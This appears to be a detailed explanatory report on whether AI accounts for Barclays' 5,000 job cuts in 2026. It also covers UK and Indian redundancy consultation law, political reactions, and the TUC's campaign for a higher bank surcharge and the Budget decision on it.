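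The AI tool that Barclays has described in most detail cannot explain the fall in calls. It summarises conversations between customers and staff, so it is used only once a customer has rung. It can shorten the work on each call, because employees no longer have to type up notes. That would fit Cross's separate claim that technology inside the call centres had made staff more productive, although she did not name AI there either.

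Barclays said in February that the tool had summarised more than 8 million calls since its launch the previous October, Short reported. The bank mentioned efficiency gains but did not say how much time the tool saved per call. If each summary saved one minute, the tool would have saved about 133,000 hours over roughly four months, equal to the work of about 220 full-time employees. At two minutes a call, the figure would be about 440 employees. Both estimates are a small part of 5,000 posts, though Barclays may have extended the tool since February, which would raise them.

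The bank's managers had also said that such tools would not lead to job losses. According to Short, Venkatakrishnan said earlier in 2026 that Barclays' use of AI to monitor customer service calls improved efficiency without putting jobs at risk. Ingham reported that in April Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, compared AI with the arrival of cash machines, after which he said banks redeployed staff instead of making them redundant. Either both men were right and AI in customer service explains few of the redundancies, or they were wrong and Barclays changed its mind within about six months and has not said why.

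The link between AI and job cuts is even weaker in branches. According to Mawson, Cross attributed the fall in employees per branch to staffing changes and did not name any technology. Customers who bank by phone visit branches less often, and a bank can respond with fewer counters and shorter rotas. Jobs lost that way are part of an older trend than the one Graham was attacking.

### The comparison with 2023

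Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, when it used AI far less than it does now. Those cuts also fell mainly on support work and were slightly larger as a share of the workforce, at about 6% compared with 5.4% for the 2026 cuts. Barclays could therefore make cuts of this size and kind within a year without new AI tools.

The close resemblance between the 2026 cuts and those of 2023 is the best evidence that the 2026 programme is mostly ordinary cost-cutting, but it is not conclusive. A bank that merges two departments can remove the duplicate manager only once. Barclays may have removed the easiest posts in 2023 and needed new technology to go further, in which case AI could be responsible for the 2026 cuts despite the resemblance.

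A second round also has a simpler explanation, though. The workforce grew between the two rounds, and buying Tesco Bank left Barclays with overlapping operations to cut even without AI, since a buyer usually wants to remove the second finance department and the second set of computer systems. It is unknown how many of the 5,000 posts come from that merger.

The size of the round also followed from a financial plan. Barclays set its three-year savings target before it announced how many jobs would go. Such a target pushes every department to find savings, whether or not it has a useful AI tool. But the plan may have assumed gains from AI from the start, so the early target does not show that Barclays added AI later for appearances.

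### Cutting ahead of the technology

In May 2026 Venkatakrishnan said that AI's "fundamental impact" was coming but that he did not quite see it "yet", according to Norman's November article. Barclays was already cutting jobs by then, so its chief executive saw no fundamental effect from AI during most of the period in which the bank cut the first 1,000 or so. His remark does not rule out smaller effects, such as quicker coding.

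By the end of July the bank was planning a much larger round of cuts for the rest of the year. AI tools improved quickly over the summer, and Barclays may have seen results that Venkatakrishnan had not seen in May. But large companies take months to test a tool, train staff and reorganise teams. If AI is the reason for many of the remaining 4,000 cuts, some of them are probably based on what the bank expects its tools to do in 2027 rather than on work the tools had already taken over.

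His October remarks are consistent with this. He said that AI "may have a more important role to play in the future", which is a hedged forecast. Barclays was also still testing AI with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, in a programme due to end in December. Ingham did not report which application the bank was testing, so the programme is only slight evidence that some of the tools were unfinished.

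The October statements do not establish that Barclays cut jobs before AI could do the work. Cross spoke about developers in the present tense, and none of the reported remarks describes posts being cut before a tool was ready. The timing matters to the remaining staff, who should cope if AI has already taken over the work but will have to cover for their former colleagues if the bank has misjudged the technology, until the tools improve or Barclays hires again.

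AI can also lead to job cuts without doing anyone's work, if a company dismisses people to free up money for AI. Barclays said its cuts were meant to create "capacity for investment", and technology is among its investments. An employee who loses a job for that reason might well blame AI, but in the bank's accounts the cut would look the same as one that paid for new branches.

### What outsiders said

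Maple, an academic at Warwick and a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, gave the most direct independent judgment. He has no obvious stake in the dispute but, like everyone else outside the bank, was relying on public statements. He told Cameron that it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also carrying out a wide programme to cut costs and modernise. He still saw the announcement as a significant sign that investment in AI was "beginning to influence employment decisions in banking".

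Bill Borden, head of financial services at Microsoft, went further, saying AI would eliminate a layer of repetitive, manual tasks in banking, according to Koopman (2026), in *Microsoft boss says AI will reshape banking jobs*. Microsoft sells AI tools to banks, so Borden has a commercial interest in banks believing this. He has an equal interest in reassuring them that the tools will not simply destroy jobs, and he asked what "higher-value work" an analyst might do with the time saved. He spoke on 21 October, the day before the announcement, and mainly about junior analysts who review data and prepare presentations, so his remarks are not evidence about why Barclays is cutting developers or branch staff.

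Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays, expected banks to adopt AI one task at a time rather than use it to run the whole bank, Short reported. He too has a commercial interest, because he founded 10x Banking, which sells banks the core systems that such tools would have to connect to. His description fits what Barclays has disclosed: a tool that summarises calls, another that monitors them, and AI help for developers.

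Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, made the comment closest to Unite's. He said in May that companies with too much bureaucracy "may use AI to cover up" the fact that they should never have hired certain people. He did not mention Barclays, and as the head of a competitor he is hardly neutral. He has also said that AI itself will eliminate jobs. Like Graham, he suspects employers of using AI as cover, but he thinks the posts were never needed, whereas she thinks the bank is discarding skilled and loyal people it ought to keep.

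### How often employers' claims about AI hold up

Figures from the wider economy show how often employers blame AI for job cuts, but they are much weaker evidence of how often employers are right. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps companies and dismissed employees with redundancy, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 573,195 planned cuts from January to September 2026. Employers attributed 120,136 of them, or 21%, to AI, more than to any other reason.

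MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026) called AI the leading reason "at least stated". The qualification is necessary because Challenger records the reasons employers give and does not check whether AI is doing the work. It also counts planned cuts that may take several years to carry out. The share of cuts attributed to AI varies a good deal from month to month. In September employers cited AI for 3,961 of 43,281 cuts, or 9%, less than half the proportion for the year so far.

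Another count, by the website Layoffs.fyi, listed 93,217 people in the technology sector who had lost jobs by October in 116 rounds of cuts linked to AI. According to Mawson, it includes companies that replaced people with AI, cut staff to pay for AI, or lost business because of AI. Most readers would take "AI job cut" to mean only the first of these.

Outside the technology sector, British American Tobacco announced an AI-driven overhaul in June that would eliminate 5,500 jobs and outsource another 3,500. More than a third of the 9,000 affected jobs would move to another employer, where people may go on doing the same work. The company can call the overhaul AI-driven without claiming that software will do all 9,000 jobs.

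In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, the consultancy, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds said AI had made little or no difference to total employment. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected a reduction over the next twelve months. If expectations proved too high by the same proportion again, about 17% would report cuts a year later.

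These percentages count organisations, not jobs, so a few very large employers could cut many posts without changing the percentages much. They also rest on managers' opinions about what AI had done, and the respondents in the two years may have differed. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it little reason to understate the effects. The survey is good evidence that managers overestimate how soon AI will let them cut staff, but weaker evidence about announcements like Barclays', because a bank that names a number and a deadline is doing more than stating a general expectation.

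The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collects reports from businesses before each meeting on interest rates. MarketWatch reported that in October, five of the Fed's 12 districts described some firms that had become more productive through AI and had then let staff numbers fall as people left, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs. The reports are anecdotes, but they describe employers who shrink slowly and without dismissals. A bank that wants to cut 4,000 posts in six months is acting quite differently, and faster than these American firms seem to have needed to because of AI alone.

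Showing how often employers tell the truth about AI layoffs would require comparing the jobs each company cut with the work its AI tools had taken over. None of these figures comes from such a comparison. Until someone makes one for Barclays, the wider figures are a reason to be suspicious of large claims about AI, but they cannot prove any particular claim false.

### How far the evidence supports Unite

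The evidence partly supports Graham if she meant that AI has little to do with the cuts. It suggests that AI was a real but probably minor cause, with the strongest effect among developers and little or none in branches. Older technology, simpler processes and a savings target more easily explain the rest of the cuts. The claim about developers is plausible, and nothing in the record suggests that Cross invented it.

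The word "excuse" fits less well, because an employer using AI as an excuse would probably blame it for most of the cuts, and Barclays did not. Given a direct opportunity to blame AI, Venkatakrishnan credited years of investment and simpler processes. He and Graham disagree less about how much AI explains than their public exchange suggests. Headlines linked all 5,000 cuts to AI more firmly than he did. Barclays is partly responsible for that impression, because it mentioned AI in its quarterly report and declined to say how many posts were involved.

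Graham's charge is stronger if she meant that AI does not force the bank to dismiss anyone. Barclays chose to cut 5,000 posts by a fixed date. It has not published how many of those posts it removed through dismissals or how many people it redeployed, so it is unclear whether it seriously considered the alternatives.

Unite could test the bank's explanation with information Barclays should already have, including how many developers are leaving, when each team began using AI, and the team's output before and after. Hiring in 2027 will provide another check. If Barclays hires developers or contractors for the same work, the 2026 cuts went further than its technology allowed.

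## What redundancy law lets the union demand

British law entitles Unite to some of the information it would need to test the bank's explanation. Under section 188 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, an employer planning large-scale redundancies in England, Wales or Scotland must give staff representatives its reasons in writing and discuss with them how to avoid the dismissals. Unite can use these talks, known as collective consultation, to press for retraining and redeployment, but not to block the cuts.

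### When an employer must consult

The duty to consult applies when an employer proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. An establishment can be wider than a single workplace but is not necessarily the whole organisation, according to *When consultation is required*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on employment relations. Barclays could easily reach 20 redundancies at its Canary Wharf headquarters or its Glasgow campus.

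Job cuts spread across branches might not trigger collective consultation. For example, if the bank made two people redundant at each of 150 branches, and each branch counted as a separate establishment, the law would not require collective consultation for any of the 300 redundancies. Barclays could still choose to consult, or an agreement with Unite could oblige it to.

Barclays must consult even if AI was only an excuse for the cuts. Under the duty to consult, a redundancy is any dismissal for reasons unrelated to the individual, which covers both jobs taken over by software and jobs cut to save money.

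The duty to consult depends on how many dismissals an employer proposes, so posts that Barclays leaves empty when people resign do not count. Volunteers and people offered other jobs still count towards the threshold of 20. Acas' *When you must consult* gives the example of an employer that proposes to make 30 people redundant and must still consult even though it offers 15 of them other roles.

Splitting the cuts into batches is riskier for staff, because employees already covered by one consultation do not count towards the total for the next. A bank that consulted over 90 posts at a site and later proposed another 15 there might not have to consult collectively about the 15. Acas warns employers not to stagger redundancies to avoid the duty, and an employment tribunal can order compensation if it finds that they did.

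### Who takes part

Barclays must consult Unite about the roughly 35,000 staff for whom it recognises the union. If enough of the other 10,000 or so UK employees are at risk, the bank must consult representatives they have elected.

The talks also cover people who keep their jobs but are affected by the cuts, such as a compliance officer who takes over a departing colleague's cases. The 1992 Act requires Barclays to give representatives suitable facilities, such as a meeting room, and access to the affected staff.

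Barclays employs people through more than one company, and the decision to cut jobs may come from the parent. The company that employs the staff remains responsible for consultation even if the parent fails to pass on the necessary information.

### How the timetable fits the year-end deadline

Consultation must begin "in good time". If the employer proposes 20 to 99 redundancies at one establishment, consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect. For 100 or more, the minimum is 45 days. The dates below are illustrative because Barclays has not published a start date for any consultation.

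| Redundancies proposed | Minimum period | Earliest dismissal if talks began on 22 October | Latest start for a dismissal on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 99 | 30 days | About 21 November | About 1 December |
| 100 or more | 45 days | About 6 December | About 16 November |

A large British redundancy round that began with the October announcement could therefore finish by the end of the year, but with little time to spare. Barclays may have started some consultations earlier, because it had been removing posts since the first half of 2026.

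Individual notice periods make the deadline tighter. By law, an employee with 12 or more years' service is entitled to 12 weeks' notice. For that person to work the full period and leave on 31 December, Barclays would have had to give notice by 8 October, two weeks before it announced the cuts. It can avoid this by paying people instead of having them work their notice, if their contracts allow it or they agree.

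The talks can last longer than the minimum periods. GOV.UK's *Making staff redundant* sets no maximum, so Unite could ask for more time to arrange retraining. Barclays would not have to agree, and its promise to investors to finish by the end of the year gives it a reason to refuse.

That promise is also in tension with Acas' *When to begin consultation*, which says employers must not decide on any redundancies before consulting. A worldwide target does not by itself breach this rule, because Barclays could still have been open to persuasion about which British posts to cut, or whether to cut any. But the target leaves less to negotiate. If Unite saved 200 posts in Britain, the bank would have to cut 200 elsewhere or miss the figure it had given shareholders.

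### What Barclays must disclose

The employer must put the following in writing:

- the reasons for the proposed redundancies
- how many employees it proposes to dismiss, and of what description
- how many employees of each description work at the establishment
- how it will choose who goes
- how it will carry out the dismissals, and over what period
- how it will calculate any redundancy pay above the legal minimum
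- how many agency workers it uses, where, and for what work.

This would give Unite much of the information that outsiders lack, including the number of developers at risk at each British site where the duty applies. Unite could also use the information on agency workers. If Barclays proposed to dismiss 100 developers while agency staff wrote software in another department, the union could ask why the bank did not end the agency contracts first.

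The list does not mention AI, but if AI is one of the reasons for a redundancy, the bank has to say so. The courts have also extended what the parties must discuss. Personnel Today explained that, in a case between UK Coal Mining and the National Union of Mineworkers, the judges decided that an employer must consult over the business reasons for redundancies as part of discussing how to avoid them.

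Unite could ask which tasks an AI tool had taken over and why the team now needed fewer people. If the bank replied only that "technology" had made staff more productive, Unite could argue that the answer was too vague for a serious discussion. But the law does not expressly entitle the union to the bank's productivity data or its contracts with AI suppliers, so a tribunal might accept a fairly general explanation.

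### Negotiation without a veto

The talks must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and softening their consequences. These include retraining and redeployment, which Unite asked for in October, and would also include a hiring freeze, a call for volunteers or better severance pay. The employer must conduct the talks "with a view to reaching agreement", so it cannot merely present its plan and wait 45 days.

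Consultation does not give the union a veto. Acas advises that the talks can end without agreement. If Barclays properly considers a proposal and rejects it, the bank can go ahead with the cuts.

Unite's legal position is strongest when it proposes a specific alternative to the cuts. A list of 60 vacancies that 60 named employees could fill after three months' training, for example, is much harder to dismiss without an explanation than an argument that Barclays is too profitable to cut jobs, which gives managers little to consider.

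### The notice to government

An employer proposing redundancies on this scale must also notify the business secretary, using form HR1. The same 30-day and 45-day minimums apply, and the form must arrive before the employer gives any affected employee notice of dismissal. Staff representatives receive a copy.

The form gives the government time to prepare help for people who lose their jobs. Ministers can ask the employer for further information but have no power under these provisions to block the redundancies. The law does not require anyone to publish the form, so ministers and Unite could know how many jobs were at risk at a British site while the public did not.

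Failure to notify is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Under the 1992 Act, a director or manager can be guilty as well as the company if they consented to the failure or it resulted from their neglect.

### The penalty for failing to consult

If an employer does not consult properly, an employment tribunal can order it to pay affected staff a "protective award", a number of days' pay based on how serious the failure was. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay. GOV.UK's *Collective Redundancy* says the higher limit applies to dismissals on or after 6 April 2026, so it covers any made after the October announcement.

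There is no cap on the weekly pay used in the calculation. As an illustration, take 1,000 employees who each earn £800 a week:

| Maximum award | Weeks' pay | Per employee | For 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (old limit) | 12.9 | About £10,300 | About £10.3m |
| 180 days (current limit) | 25.7 | About £20,600 | About £20.6m |

For Barclays, £20.6m is a modest sum, between 3% and 4% of what it expects to spend on restructuring in 2026. The cost of complying is a more relevant comparison. Keeping the same 1,000 people on the payroll for a 45-day consultation would cost about £5.1m, so ignoring the duty to consult could cost four times as much as complying, up from twice as much under the old limit. The higher limit gives a large employer a stronger financial reason to consult, but no additional reason to agree to anything.

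Working Families' *Collective consultation* explains that only the union can bring a claim when an employer fails to consult a recognised union. If Unite chose not to claim, a Barclays employee in a group it represents could not do so alone. There is no sign that Unite has accused Barclays of breaking these rules.

The deadline for a claim has traditionally been three months after the last dismissal. For events from 1 October 2026, the limit for most tribunal claims is six months, according to *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a notice from the Eastern No5 Branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). "Most" may not include protective awards, so a cautious union would still claim within three months.

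Winning a claim does not restore anyone's job. *What's in the Employment Rights Act?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, records that Parliament considered adding "interim relief" but the government left it out. Interim relief is an emergency order that can keep an employment contract in force until a tribunal hears the case.

### What changes in 2027

The Department for Business and Trade acknowledged in its consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) that the 20-person test has allowed some employers to dismiss thousands of people across many sites without collective consultation. The 2025 Act adds a second test, which counts proposed redundancies across the whole employer. The government plans to introduce it in April 2027, too late for cuts that Barclays completes by the end of 2026.

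Ministers had not announced the threshold by late October. According to Bowery in *ERA reforms in depth*, a briefing from the law firm Burges Salmon, they preferred a fixed figure, and the options were 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. In the earlier illustration of 300 redundancies across 150 branches, Barclays would have to consult if the threshold were 250 but not if it were 500.

Only redundancies within the same employing company would count. If two Barclays companies each proposed 200 scattered redundancies, neither would reach a threshold of 250, even though the group was cutting 400 posts.

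Bowery wrote that the government has also suggested raising the minimum consultation period for 100 or more redundancies from 45 days to 90. That would affect a programme like this one much more than the new threshold would. With a 90-day minimum and talks that began on 22 October, the bank could not have dismissed anyone before about 20 January 2027, which is after its deadline.

Two other reforms take effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. Employees will need six months' service, instead of two years, to claim unfair dismissal. The limit on compensation, currently the lower of a year's pay and £123,543, will disappear. An employee with one year's service will generally be unable to claim if Barclays dismisses them on 31 December, but could if dismissed a day later. This gives any employer a reason to finish redundancies before the new year. Barclays has an ordinary explanation for its deadline,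 though, because its financial year and current cost programme both end on 31 December.

The government plans to restrict "fire and replace", in which an employer dismisses staff and brings in contractors or agency workers to do substantially the same job, in March 2027. Such a dismissal will be automatically unfair unless the employer faces financial collapse and could not reasonably have avoided the dismissal. Lewis Silkin describes the rule as covering replacement by other people, so a bank that replaced a developer with a contractor could break it, but probably not if it used an AI tool instead.

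### Whether the law covers AI itself

No British law specifically requires an employer to disclose or negotiate over plans to replace work with AI. The redundancy rules apply only once the employer proposes dismissals, and by then it may have bought the tool, trained staff to use it and promised the savings to investors.

Unite has other ways to seek earlier talks, though each is limited. A separate part of the 1992 Act requires employers to give a recognised union information it needs for collective bargaining. This could include plans for new technology if the two sides already bargain over the jobs or working conditions affected. However, the employer can withhold some confidential information and does not have to reach a deal.

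Acas says employees in organisations with at least 50 staff can also request a formal agreement to be informed and consulted about important decisions. A request normally needs the support of 2% of employees. If a single company employed all 45,000 of the bank's UK staff, that would be 900 people, fewer than signed September's letter about office attendance. An existing agreement could make the process harder, and the right to be consulted does not give employees a say in the decision.

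Unions want a duty that begins before an employer introduces the technology. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. The bill would require employers to assess the risks of certain AI systems and consult workers and their unions before using them. Parliament has not enacted it.

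The TUC's draft mainly addresses "high-risk" decisions that AI makes or helps to make about workers, such as whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. Those would plainly include ranking Barclays staff for redundancy. But a coding assistant that allowed eight developers to do the work of ten makes no decision about any of them, so the proposed duty might not apply to it. A law aimed at the Barclays dispute would also need to cover AI that reduces the amount of work available.

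Unite also encourages its representatives to negotiate "new technology agreements", under which an employer promises to discuss new systems before introducing them. These agreements can cover job losses directly, but they depend on the employer being willing to sign.

### The rules in India

None of these British rights would normally help a Barclays employee in Pune or Chennai. India's main law on redundancy is the Industrial Relations Code 2020, which took effect in November 2025 and replaced a 1947 act. Indian law calls most dismissals that are not a punishment "retrenchment".

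A worker with at least a year's continuous service is entitled to a month's written notice with reasons, or a month's pay instead. The worker is also entitled to compensation of 15 days' average pay for each completed year, which comes to about three months' pay after six years. The employer must notify the government and should ordinarily dismiss the most recent recruits in a category first. It must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each person it retrenches, and give former workers a chance to return if it hires again within a year.

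Factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need the government's permission before retrenching anyone, which is a much stronger control than anything in the British rules. A bank's software or back-office centre would ordinarily fall outside this requirement, however many people worked there.

Even the basic protections depend on whether an employee is legally a "worker". The definition covers people who do skilled, technical, operational or clerical work, but excludes those in mainly managerial or administrative jobs and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month. Unions argue that programmers do technical work, so they qualify whatever their salary. Employers have argued that many are managers or professionals whom the law was never meant to cover.

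Courts look at what a person actually does, so a job title such as "assistant vice-president" does not settle the question. In 2022 a labour court in Chennai ordered Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian software company, to reinstate an engineer it had dismissed in 2015, rejecting its argument that he was a manager. That ruling came under the old act, which defined the term in similar words, but it concerned one man's duties, not the status of software staff in general.

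Whether developers in India count as workers matters particularly for cuts linked to AI, because Indian law addresses new technology more directly than British law does. An employer must give workers 21 days' notice of certain changes, including an improvement of "plant or technique" that is likely to lead to retrenchment. Legislators first wrote that phrase with factory machinery in mind, and an employer could dispute whether it covers a coding assistant. If it does, and developers are workers, Barclays would have to give notice of the technology itself in India, whereas in Britain it has to consult only about the dismissals.

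## What ministers, MPs and the TUC said

No minister or MP appears to have commented on Barclays by name between 22 October and early December 2026, although any new duty on employers to consult staff about AI would need the government's support. News reports of the cuts quoted the bank's executives, Unite and outside experts. No political party seems to have issued a statement, and no Scottish minister seems to have commented on the Glasgow campus.

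This conclusion is based on press coverage, published speeches and reactions to the Budget, not on a complete check of official records. Hansard (the record of debates in Parliament), MPs' written questions, committee letters and the Scottish Parliament's proceedings could contain brief mentions that no news outlet reported. A prominent political response is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

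### What politicians could have done

Ministers had no power to stop the redundancies, but MPs could have pressed for information. For example, an MP could have asked a minister in a written question how many British redundancies Barclays had notified to the government. The minister might have refused to answer, citing commercial confidentiality, but the refusal would at least have put the issue on record.

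A select committee, a group of MPs that examines one area of policy, could have gone further by asking Venkatakrishnan to give evidence. The MPs could have asked him for the missing numbers of British posts and developers. A chief executive would find it harder to avoid those questions in a public hearing than on a results call.

The lack of a British total may help explain the silence. When a factory closes, the local MP knows roughly how many constituents will lose their jobs, but no MP knew this about the Barclays cuts. The Budget, six days later, may also have drawn political attention away from them. Both explanations are guesses, since no politician has given a reason for not commenting.

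### Standard Chartered and HSBC

Earlier AI-linked cuts at two other London-based banks offer a limited comparison. Standard Chartered plans to cut between 7,000 and 8,000 posts by 2030, depending on the report. The figures may describe the same plan, because "more than 7,000" could mean nearly 8,000.

Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, apologised for his remark about "lower-value human capital", which was easy for critics to attack. But the bank's plan appears to have survived, since the press was still reporting it in October. Venkatakrishnan said nothing as blunt about the people losing their jobs at Barclays, so politicians had less to condemn.

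HSBC's reported cut would remove 70% of its UK wealth advisers, and some customers would notice their absence. But 70% of one team can be a small number of people, and MPs can't tell from either that percentage or Barclays' total how many of their constituents will be affected.

There is no clear evidence that British ministers intervened publicly over either bank, so the comparison gives no reason to think they treated Barclays unusually gently. Barclays did have by far the shortest timetable. It planned to finish within ten weeks, while Standard Chartered allowed more than three years, long enough for ministers to ask about retraining before most of the posts had gone.

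### What the government was saying about AI and jobs

In July 2026, Kanishka Narayan became the UK's first AI minister to attend cabinet, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan made at least three public interventions on AI in October, all before Barclays announced its cuts.

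On 1 October, three weeks before the announcement, Narayan called for a middle ground between "boomerism" (uncritical enthusiasm for AI) and "doomerism" (despair about it). He thought there was too much doomerism in Westminster, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Having complained about this, he had some reason not to draw attention to 5,000 job cuts, although nothing shows that this influenced him.

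Eleven days later he gave a speech at Imperial College London. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published it as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. That department's name now covers both business and technology, so the government might not have needed to coordinate several ministries to respond to a company that was cutting jobs and citing AI.

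Narayan came closest to addressing the issue in an interview on 21 October, when he spoke of avoiding a transition as painful as the Industrial Revolution. For several decades in the early 19th century, British output per worker grew much faster than wages, and some skilled trades never recovered. The comparison implies that a technology can enrich a country while leaving many of its workers worse off. But Narayan was stating a general aim, and he cannot have been replying to Barclays, which announced its cuts the next day.

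The government had also inherited a programme on AI and work. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to study AI's effects on jobs, and a target of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. Such training is most useful to people who keep their jobs and need to learn new tools. A developer whose job was cut because colleagues now write code with AI probably already knows how to use a coding assistant, and needs a new job more than training.

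Burnham addressed AI directly on 30 November, 39 days after the announcement. In a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

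Human control in this sense means that people can direct an AI system and stop it. Barclays' managers still had that control when they decided to employ fewer developers, so an international agreement on oversight could work as Burnham hopes and leave employers as free to cut jobs as they are now. The "beneficial use" part of his plan and the committee's work might eventually extend to employment, but neither is a policy on redundancies.

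### The TUC's case for taxing banks

The TUC was already campaigning about Barclays' profits before the bank announced how many jobs it would cut. On 28 July, the day Barclays published its half-year results, the TUC (2026) called for a higher bank surcharge, a tax on bank profits on top of corporation tax. Its general secretary, Paul Nowak, said that "Barclays' bonanza profits show that banks can easily afford to pay more tax", and asked the government to spend the money on lowering energy bills.

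The surcharge was 3% on a bank's profits above £100m, after the Conservative government cut it from 8% in April 2023. The TUC (2025) argued that ministers based the cut on forecasts that proved badly wrong. Ministers began reviewing the surcharge in March 2021 and announced the cut that October, when official forecasts showed much lower interest rates than the Bank of England later set. Higher rates tend to raise bank profits because banks increase what they charge borrowers faster than what they pay savers. The TUC considered the extra profit a windfall because the banks had done little to earn it.

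A rise in the main rate of corporation tax in the same month, from 19% to 25%, more than offset the cut. The combined rate on large bank profits went up slightly, from 27% to 28%, but the cut spared banks most of an increase that other large companies had to pay in full.

In a statement on NatWest's results at the end of July, the TUC (2026) estimated how much three higher surcharge rates would raise over four years. The lowest would restore the rate to 8%, and the highest would match the windfall tax on energy companies. The table shows them alongside the rate that the chancellor, John Healey, chose in October.

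| Surcharge | Combined tax rate | Extra revenue | Average extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Budget) | 31% | £1.5bn over 15 months | £1.2bn |
| 8% (TUC) | 33% | £9bn over four years | £2.25bn |
| 16% (TUC) | 41% | £24bn over four years | £6bn |
| 35% (TUC) | 60% | £60bn over four years | £15bn |

The lowest of the TUC's estimates roughly matches what the tax already raises. HM Revenue & Customs collected £1.2bn from the surcharge in 2025–26, according to EconoTimes' *UK Bank Tax Debate Puts TUC’s £9 Billion Revenue Estimate Before Budget* (2026). At a rate of 3%, that is £400m per percentage point. The TUC's figure for an 8% surcharge implies £450m a point, which is plausible if taxable profits grow. The TUC reported that NatWest's half-year profit rose by a fifth, and Barclays' profit also rose strongly.

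Its highest estimate is much harder to believe. The figure for a 35% surcharge implies about £470m for each percentage point, so it does not appear to allow for banks changing their behaviour, even when the combined tax rate reaches 60%. An international bank facing that rate would have a strong reason to book more of its profit abroad or do less business in Britain. Revenue would also fall if interest rates fell. The 2025 paper partly allowed for this by proposing that the government later reconsider the rate based on whether banks were still making windfall profits.

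The TUC wanted the money for a "social tariff", a cheaper energy price for low- and middle-income households, worth up to £559 a year per household. It did not propose spending any of the money on people who lose their jobs to AI.

### The banks' objections

David Postings, who runs the banking trade body UK Finance, argued against raising taxes on banks the day before Barclays announced its cuts. Postings (2026) wrote in *Budget 2026* that banks already paid billions in tax and that a chancellor who wanted growth and investment should keep taxes stable. Lenders also warned about the effect on credit, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports Healey Weighs Higher UK Bank Tax in Oct. 28 Budget* (2026). Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' capital, which they build up by retaining profits, so a tax on profits can reduce how much they are able to lend.

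The tax does reduce lending if a bank would otherwise have kept the profit to support new loans. If the bank would have returned the profit to investors, the tax mainly reduces what they receive. Barclays' £500m share buyback suggests that a shortage of capital was not limiting its lending.

Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase shares Unite's suspicion that employers use AI as cover for job cuts, but he sided with the banks over tax. In a TUC (2026) statement on the surcharge, Nowak accused him of not wanting "banks like his to pay their fair share".

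### What the Budget decided

On 28 October Healey raised the surcharge from 3% to 6%. The increase runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 March 2028, according to *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), a summary by the accountancy firm EY. He told Parliament, "I am looking to our banks to help fund breathing space for British families", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK raises bank taxes to fund energy relief for households*. The increase helps pay for measures that include a £100 energy payment.

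Norman (2026), in *Why the City isn't buying a 'time-limited' bank tax hike*, put the cost to banks at £1.5bn. This is probably the total for the whole period rather than an annual figure, because three extra percentage points would raise that much in 15 months at the 2025–26 rate of receipts. Healey's increase would therefore raise about half as much per year as the TUC's lowest proposal and, because it lasts only 15 months, a sixth as much as that proposal would over four years.

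Nowak welcomed the decision as a good start. He said Healey should be prepared to "extend it and raise it if profits remain sky-high" (Green, 2026, *Unions welcome Healey's Budget while think tanks warn of 'missed opportunities'*). In the Budget document, the government had promised not to extend it.

After the Budget, the banks complained mainly that they did not believe Labour's promise that the bank tax was temporary. Postings (2026), in *Labour must keep its promise that the bank tax is temporary*, wrote that taxes meant for temporary pressures tend to last longer than planned. Norman reported that William Chalmers, finance director of Lloyds Banking Group, called the increase "unhelpful" to the government's hopes for growth and hoped it would be limited.

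Norman cited the windfall tax on energy companies as a precedent. When the Conservatives introduced it in 2022, it was due to end in December 2025. Within about six months they moved the end date to 2028, and in 2024 Labour moved it to 2030. Healey's Budget also created a permanent levy on oil and gas revenues that applies when prices are unusually high. Writing an end date into law gives banks some protection, because ministers would have to ask Parliament to change it, but it does not bind a future Parliament. Nowak's reaction shows there will be pressure to keep the higher rate.

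### Whether anyone linked the tax to the job cuts

No one in politics or the TUC appears to have presented the tax as a response to Barclays' cuts. In his Budget statement, Nowak mentioned bank profits and energy bills but not AI, redundancies or Barclays. Healey also cited the cost of living to justify the increase. The TUC has a policy on AI at work, including the draft bill it published in 2024, but it kept that separate from its bank tax campaign.

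Unite did not make the connection in its main Budget demands either. Mahmood (2026), in *What trade union leaders want to see in John Healey’s budget*, collected union leaders' proposals five days after the Barclays announcement. Unite's Sharon Graham wanted an end to the freeze on tax thresholds, a wealth tax, a cap on energy companies' profits and more public investment. Some of her remarks came from an interview at the Labour conference, before Barclays announced the cuts, so it means little that she didn't mention the bank in them. Fran Heathcote of the Public and Commercial Services Union proposed an excess profits levy that would include banks, but her main concern was the cost of living and public sector pay.

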